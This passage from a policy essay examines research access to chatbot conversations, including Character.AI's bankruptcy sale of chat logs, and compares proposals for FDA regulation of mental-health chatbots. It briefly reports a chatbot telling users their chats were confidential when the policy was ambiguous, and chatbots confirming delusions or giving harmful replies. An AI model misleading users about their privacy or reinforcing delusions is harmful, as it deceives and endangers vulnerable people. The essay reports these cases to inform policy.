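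That filing stems from the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, which is selling its assets, including its users' conversations. The case shows how little control people have over what they tell chatbots. According to the filing, the company's privacy policy is "ambiguous" about selling chat histories, but when users asked, the chatbot told them their conversations were confidential.

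Character.AI holds chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which draws on a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale after attorneys general from several states raised concerns. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that by the end of November, 42 attorneys general opposed the auction, which then included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts.

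On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will receive chat histories so that users can keep their accounts, but no data from under-18 accounts. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

Keeping teenagers' conversations from a buyer is right, but they are also some of the best records of how teenagers talk to a companion chatbot. If the company deletes them, researchers will never be able to study them. A court could order a university or public archive to hold a protected copy. This would require strict access rules and a decision about whether anyone can consent on behalf of two million children.

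Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health at least once a month. Some believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered these conversations as it covers sessions with a therapist, which it generally doesn't. The participants also tended to treat emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial or location data. The study was small and recruited everyone through one online panel, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. They still matter for consent, because someone who thinks the law already protects their messages hasn't really agreed to share them by accepting a company's terms.

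A study that collects conversations needs to ask participants for their chat histories and medical records in separate, plainly worded requests. Participants should be able to remove conversations before they donate, even though this will bias the sample because some will remove the ones researchers most need. The conversations also describe partners, parents and colleagues who never agreed to take part. People in a psychotic episode may not be able to give valid consent, so researchers would have to ask them after they recover.

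Participants also risk having their conversations used as evidence in a divorce or custody dispute. In the United States, researchers can get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which lets them refuse most legal demands for identifiable data. Participants should know that it protects only the researchers' copy of the conversations, not the one the company still has.

Finally, researchers have to be free to publish the result. A company that shares its data voluntarily can choose which questions to allow, and can withdraw access if it dislikes the answers. Researchers can protect themselves by publishing their analysis plan before they see any data, and by asking an independent body to hold the data so the company can't take it back partway through. The Digital Services Act helps too, because approved researchers must commit to making their results public free of charge. American companies have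 no equivalent duty, so a university that wants OpenAI's data has to get the right to publish written into its contract before the work begins.

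## Should more chatbots be regulated as devices?

American chatbot companies have no duty to let researchers publish, and most have no duty to collect data on harm. A regulator could impose such duties, most obviously by treating more chatbots as medical devices. A consumer group, two student writers at Harvard, the main associations of American psychologists and psychiatrists, and a libertarian magazine have taken positions on this. They argue mostly about safety, cost and access to care. Few discuss how much evidence about harm each approach would produce, although the amounts would differ greatly.

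### Two trials before sale

Public Citizen takes the strictest position. It wants at least two well-designed randomised trials of each therapy chatbot, perhaps comparing it with licensed therapists or drug treatment, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026). In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Abrams also asked the agency to put these chatbots in class III, the highest-risk class, by default. They would then normally need premarket approval, and later makers could not rely on an earlier product's clearance the way Click relied on Rejoyn's.

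Abrams mainly worries that poor software could replace effective treatment for people who are ill. The FDA's hypothetical chatbot is for a patient who keeps refusing therapy, and he thinks the health system should first ask why people with such serious diagnoses refuse standard care. He also distrusts the agency's record because it authorised a computer game for ADHD that he thinks has very limited benefits, if any.

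A second trial mainly guards against luck. If a chatbot has no effect, one trial still has a 2.5% chance of making it look significantly better than the control. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

Trials comparing chatbots with therapists could also reveal common harms. Suppose 5% of patients get markedly worse during ordinary therapy, and a company wants to rule out that its chatbot doubles that rate. If the chatbot is in fact no worse than therapy, each trial needs about 300 people per group, or about 1,200 people across two trials. To rule out a doubling of a crisis that happens to 1 patient in 1,000, each trial would need more than 31,000 people, half of them treated by human therapists. Makers of therapy chatbots are unlikely to pay for trials that large.

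The usual objection is that device review is too slow for AI. Otsuka finished collecting the main data from Mirai, its trial of Rejoyn, in October 2022, and the FDA cleared Rejoyn in 2024. AI companies release several new models in that time, so Jacobson warned the FDA's advisers of "regulatory lock-in", where a product is obsolete by the time the agency approves it. Zuckerman (2025) is on the other side of the debate and wants control groups, but she shares this worry. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, she asked how a trial could predict the risks of an AI therapist that changes daily.

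A maker could partly address this by freezing its model during the trial and then testing each new version against the old one. Limbic's sessions scored about the same whichever language model it used, so therapeutic skill can carry over when the model changes, but nobody has shown that safety does too.

The objection that these trials would cover too few people is harder to answer. We would learn a lot about the few therapy chatbots whose makers could afford trials, and nothing about general-purpose chatbots. If the cost drove out more makers, as Darcy says it helped to drive out Woebot, many of their users would probably turn to products that nobody had to test.

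### Going by what users do

Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, want the FDA to consider more than how developers label their chatbots. Drawing on research at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, they report that language models regularly serve as mental health tools whatever their developers call them. They say many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules. They argue that the wellness label no longer matches the risk if a chatbot simulates a clinician or delivers structured therapy.

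*The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) cites a survey of people with mental health conditions in which 48.7% had used a language model for psychological support in the past year. Of those users, 63.4% said their mental health had improved and 9% said they had received a harmful response. Both figures are the users' own judgements, and a person whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may well count the conversation as helpful.

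Quincy Martin and Alex Peile go further in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, arguing that the FDA already has the power it needs over products like ChatGPT Health. They point out that one function with a medical purpose is enough to make a product a device, and that OpenAI knows people bring it health questions. They argue that if OpenAI doesn't build in barriers that stop people from using ChatGPT Health for diagnosis, that design choice is evidence of intent.

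The absence of a barrier is weak evidence of a maker's intent. A search engine also lets people look up a blemish on their skin, but few would say its maker intends to diagnose them. The inference is more plausible for ChatGPT Health, which reads people's medical records, than for the ordinary ChatGPT. The FDA would also face opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has told the agency that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question its authority even over devices that can do a doctor's work. A company that disputed that its chatbot was a device could spend years in court before handing over any data.

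A rule based on use would also need a threshold, and whether a chatbot crossed it would depend on what was measured. In the trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks, only 3.2% of participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. By that measure, ChatGPT is hardly a mental health tool. But OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is far more than any clinic sees. Under either measure, companies would have to count these conversations, and the counts would be useful evidence in themselves. However, unless every company had to count in the same way, the rule would penalise the companies that looked hardest for such conversations.

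### Leaving them alone

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues the opposite. It accepts that Rejoyn should meet a high standard, since Otsuka sells it as a treatment for depression. But it argues that wellness chatbots don't fit the legal definition of a device, because they offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises and do not claim to diagnose or treat anyone. Device status would bring a registration fee of $11,423 a year, plus the much larger cost of premarket studies and postmarket reports. According to the article, users would then pay more or lose a service that is open all night, at a time when therapists are scarce. It adds that companies are already improving safety on their own, citing Anthropic's work with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation.

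Supporters of regulation usually give too little weight to access to care. According to Jacobson's slides, three in five people with a mental disorder don't receive even minimally adequate care. If a chatbot helps some of them, delaying it by two years leaves them ill for longer, a harm that safety trials don't measure.

The article's evidence of benefit is weaker. It relies on results from Therabot, which was a treatment for people with disorders and not a wellness app, and on loneliness figures from Slingshot, whose study had no control group. The claim that these products never promise treatment is also too broad, since Public Citizen reported in its newsletter that some offered a "free personal AI therapist".

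Reason's writer could have pointed out that good studies of harm don't require device status. Academics and companies ran the four-week ChatGPT trial, the two-week break from AI and the Character.AI survey, though no device rule required them to. But no company has to run or publish such studies, and universities and OpenAI, the two largest producers of evidence on ordinary users, choose their own questions.

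### Proposals that do not depend on device status

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI sent the FDA a joint response with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon University (Stanford HAI, 2025). They assume that people will keep using chatbots for their mental health whatever the rules are, and want to reduce the harm.

Their most practical idea is that companies should open the user-facing version of a chatbot to outside testers, with a trusted independent body running the tests. Researchers usually test a language model through an interface meant for programmers, but the app that people use can have a memory, a choice of personalities and more frequent updates. A chatbot that passes the researchers' tests may therefore behave differently on someone's phone. The group suggests the US standards agency NIST as a model, since it tests face recognition software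 that companies submit and measures its accuracy and demographic bias. Companies would also have to report how they detect crises, which classifiers they use and how clinicians took part.

Such tests are cheap and fast. If a tester ran 3,000 simulated crises and the chatbot handled them all properly, the rule of three would put its failure rate in such conversations below 1 in 1,000. But the group itself warns that benchmarks measure how a model behaves and can't support claims about patients' health. It also questions how well simulated patients represent real ones, because results can reflect the quirks of the model playing the patient.

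The group would also require companies to designate a separate version of their chatbot for therapy, with stricter safeguards. Under present US law, that designation would be strong evidence of a medical purpose, so the therapy version would probably count as a device, while the ordinary version, where most conversations take place, would not.

The American Psychological Association wants clear standards and stronger evidence requirements for all digital tools that people use for mental health, overseen by a new body or by several agencies together. *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) reports that Wright, who presented the association's position to the FDA's advisers, gave the highest priority to a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate actively. The list would let clinicians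 and patients see which products the agency had examined. But the FDA doesn't require companies that make low-risk wellness products to register, so it would first have to find out which products exist.

In an October letter to the FDA, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) asked for evaluation with the symptom scales that psychiatrists already use, such as the PHQ-9, in place of general language tests. It also asked that companies disclose every update, keep records of what their models write, and bear more of the legal liability that now falls on doctors. In a second letter in November, the association asked that evaluation of devices begin within three months and continue with each change to the underlying model. It added that many chatbots will fall outside the FDA's authority and that someone should still monitor those in public use for harms such as suicidal ideation. The FDA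 can't require monitoring of products outside its authority, so Congress, a state or another agency would have to.

Jacobson proposes that the FDA keep up with rapid change by reviewing the company instead of each product. His experience with Therabot is why he puts so much weight on a developer's methods. When his team trained a model on posts from mental health forums, it reinforced depressive talk. A version trained on transcripts of real psychotherapy gave clinically appropriate replies less than 15% of the time, while one trained on dialogues written by experts did so more than 85% of the time. An inspector could check how a company chooses its training data, tests for crises and controls updates, and the findings would stay relevant when the model changed.

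The FDA has tried something similar. From 2017 to 2022 it ran a pilot called precertification with nine companies, including Apple and Pear Therapeutics, and concluded that it would need new legislation to regulate software this way. Pear's bankruptcy in 2023 illustrates why a good review of a company is a poor guide to who will be maintaining its software three years later. Finding that a company's procedures are sound also doesn't show how many users got worse.

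### The evidence each would produce

| Proposal | Users it covers | Comparison group | What outsiders see | First results | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two randomised trials before sale | Trial patients, and buyers of authorised therapy chatbots | Yes | A summary, if the FDA authorises the product | Years | An agreed plan for changes, or a new review |
| Device status based on actual use | Potentially every user of a popular chatbot | Only if the FDA asks for one | The same summary | Years, perhaps after a lawsuit | The same |
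| No new device rules | Whoever companies and academics choose to study | Sometimes | Whatever they publish | At any time, or never | Nothing has to happen |
| Outside tests and company reports | Simulated users, plus counts of real ones | Other chatbots | Test scores and reports | Days for tests, up to a year for reports | Testers repeat the tests |
| Standards for every mental health tool | All users, in principle | Depends on the standard | A public list of products | After a new body exists | Monitoring continues |
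| Monitoring of all chatbots in public use | All users, including suicidal people | No | Summaries of the monitoring | About three months | A new evaluation |
| Review of companies | Users of the companies reviewed | Only if a company runs a trial | Nothing, unless the FDA publishes its findings | After each inspection | The company tests it and the FDA audits the tests |

Randomised trials are the only option in the table that would reliably show whether a chatbot causes a harm, but they cover the fewest people. The proposals that reach everyone would show how often something goes wrong, but not how often it would have happened without the chatbot. Public Citizen's demand for randomised evidence is reasonable for a company that wants to sell a treatment for depression, because a trial of ordinary size could detect the common harms and patients can't easily judge the product themselves. Two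 trials may be more than a small company can manage, and one good trial with independent investigators, which the FDA's advisers also favoured, would provide most of the same evidence about harm.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of letting AI companies voluntarily file confidential information about their models, such as when a model refuses requests and how the company controls versions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a company could do this without becoming responsible for any particular device. FDA reviewers of a therapy chatbot would then know more about its underlying model, but nobody outside the agency would see the file. Filing would also not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*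 (2026) notes.

### A chatbot that disclaims medical use

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 100 million weekly users and terms of service that say it is not for medical use. The maker's software finds signs of suicidal planning in 150,000 of them each week, or 0.15%, the same share OpenAI estimated. The FDA's advisers did not cover products of this kind when they met in November 2025, so the agency has no advice from them on what to do.

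The trials Public Citizen proposes would not cover this chatbot, because its maker doesn't offer therapy. Extending the requirement would be awkward, since premarket review makes little sense for a product already on 100 million phones. The FDA would have to order the maker to stop something, and the easiest way to comply would be to have the chatbot give a crisis number and refuse to say more. That might save lives, or it might cut off people who had nobody else to talk to at the time. Neither the maker nor the FDA would find out which happened, because the conversations that could have shown it would no longer take place.

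Martin and Peile's argument leads to much the same result. If missing barriers are evidence of a medical purpose, the maker's best defence is to add barriers. It could also train the chatbot to assess how much danger a user is in and keep talking with them through the night, but doing so looks far more like a medical function than refusing does.

Under Singh and colleagues' approach, the chatbot is plainly a mental health tool for these 150,000 people, regardless of its terms, and this description best fits the facts. The FDA would still have to decide whether the whole chatbot is a device or only its conversations about suicide. Regulating only those conversations would limit the burden, but a conversation that turns to suicide may have begun with a question about homework, and the earlier part often explains the later one.

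If the FDA doesn't regulate the chatbot, as Reason's writer would prefer, its maker may still improve it. OpenAI, for example, improved ChatGPT's replies about suicide and published the results. But if a competitor published no figures, the public couldn't tell whether it had made the same change or done nothing.

Reviewing companies suits chatbot makers better than reviewing products, because a maker may change its model every few weeks. But a maker that disclaims medical use has no reason to volunteer for inspection, so a new law would have to make the review compulsory for large chatbots.

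The public list that Wright wants would help a little here. A doctor whose patient mentions the chatbot could check the list, see that it is missing, and tell the patient that the FDA has never examined it. The association's wider standards would cover the chatbot, but they haven't been written yet.

Stanford HAI's proposals would produce evidence soonest. Testers could run thousands of simulated crises on the real app on the day of each update, and the maker would have to explain how it arrived at its figure of 150,000. Neither step requires deciding whether the chatbot is a device. The psychiatrists' monitoring would add evidence about real people, if a law required it. The maker could invite a random sample of the 150,000 to answer a short questionnaire a month later. Many wouldn't reply, and those in hospital or dead could not, but even a low response rate would provide the first information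 anyone had about what happened to the group.

Neither proposal includes a comparison group, but this maker could create one at little cost by staggering an update. If a million randomly chosen users kept the old model for one more week while another million got the new one, the maker could reliably detect a change of about 10% in the share who show signs of suicidal planning, provided it used the same detector for both groups. A regulator that required large chatbot companies to report this comparison with every major update would learn whether each new model made things better or worse, though not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.
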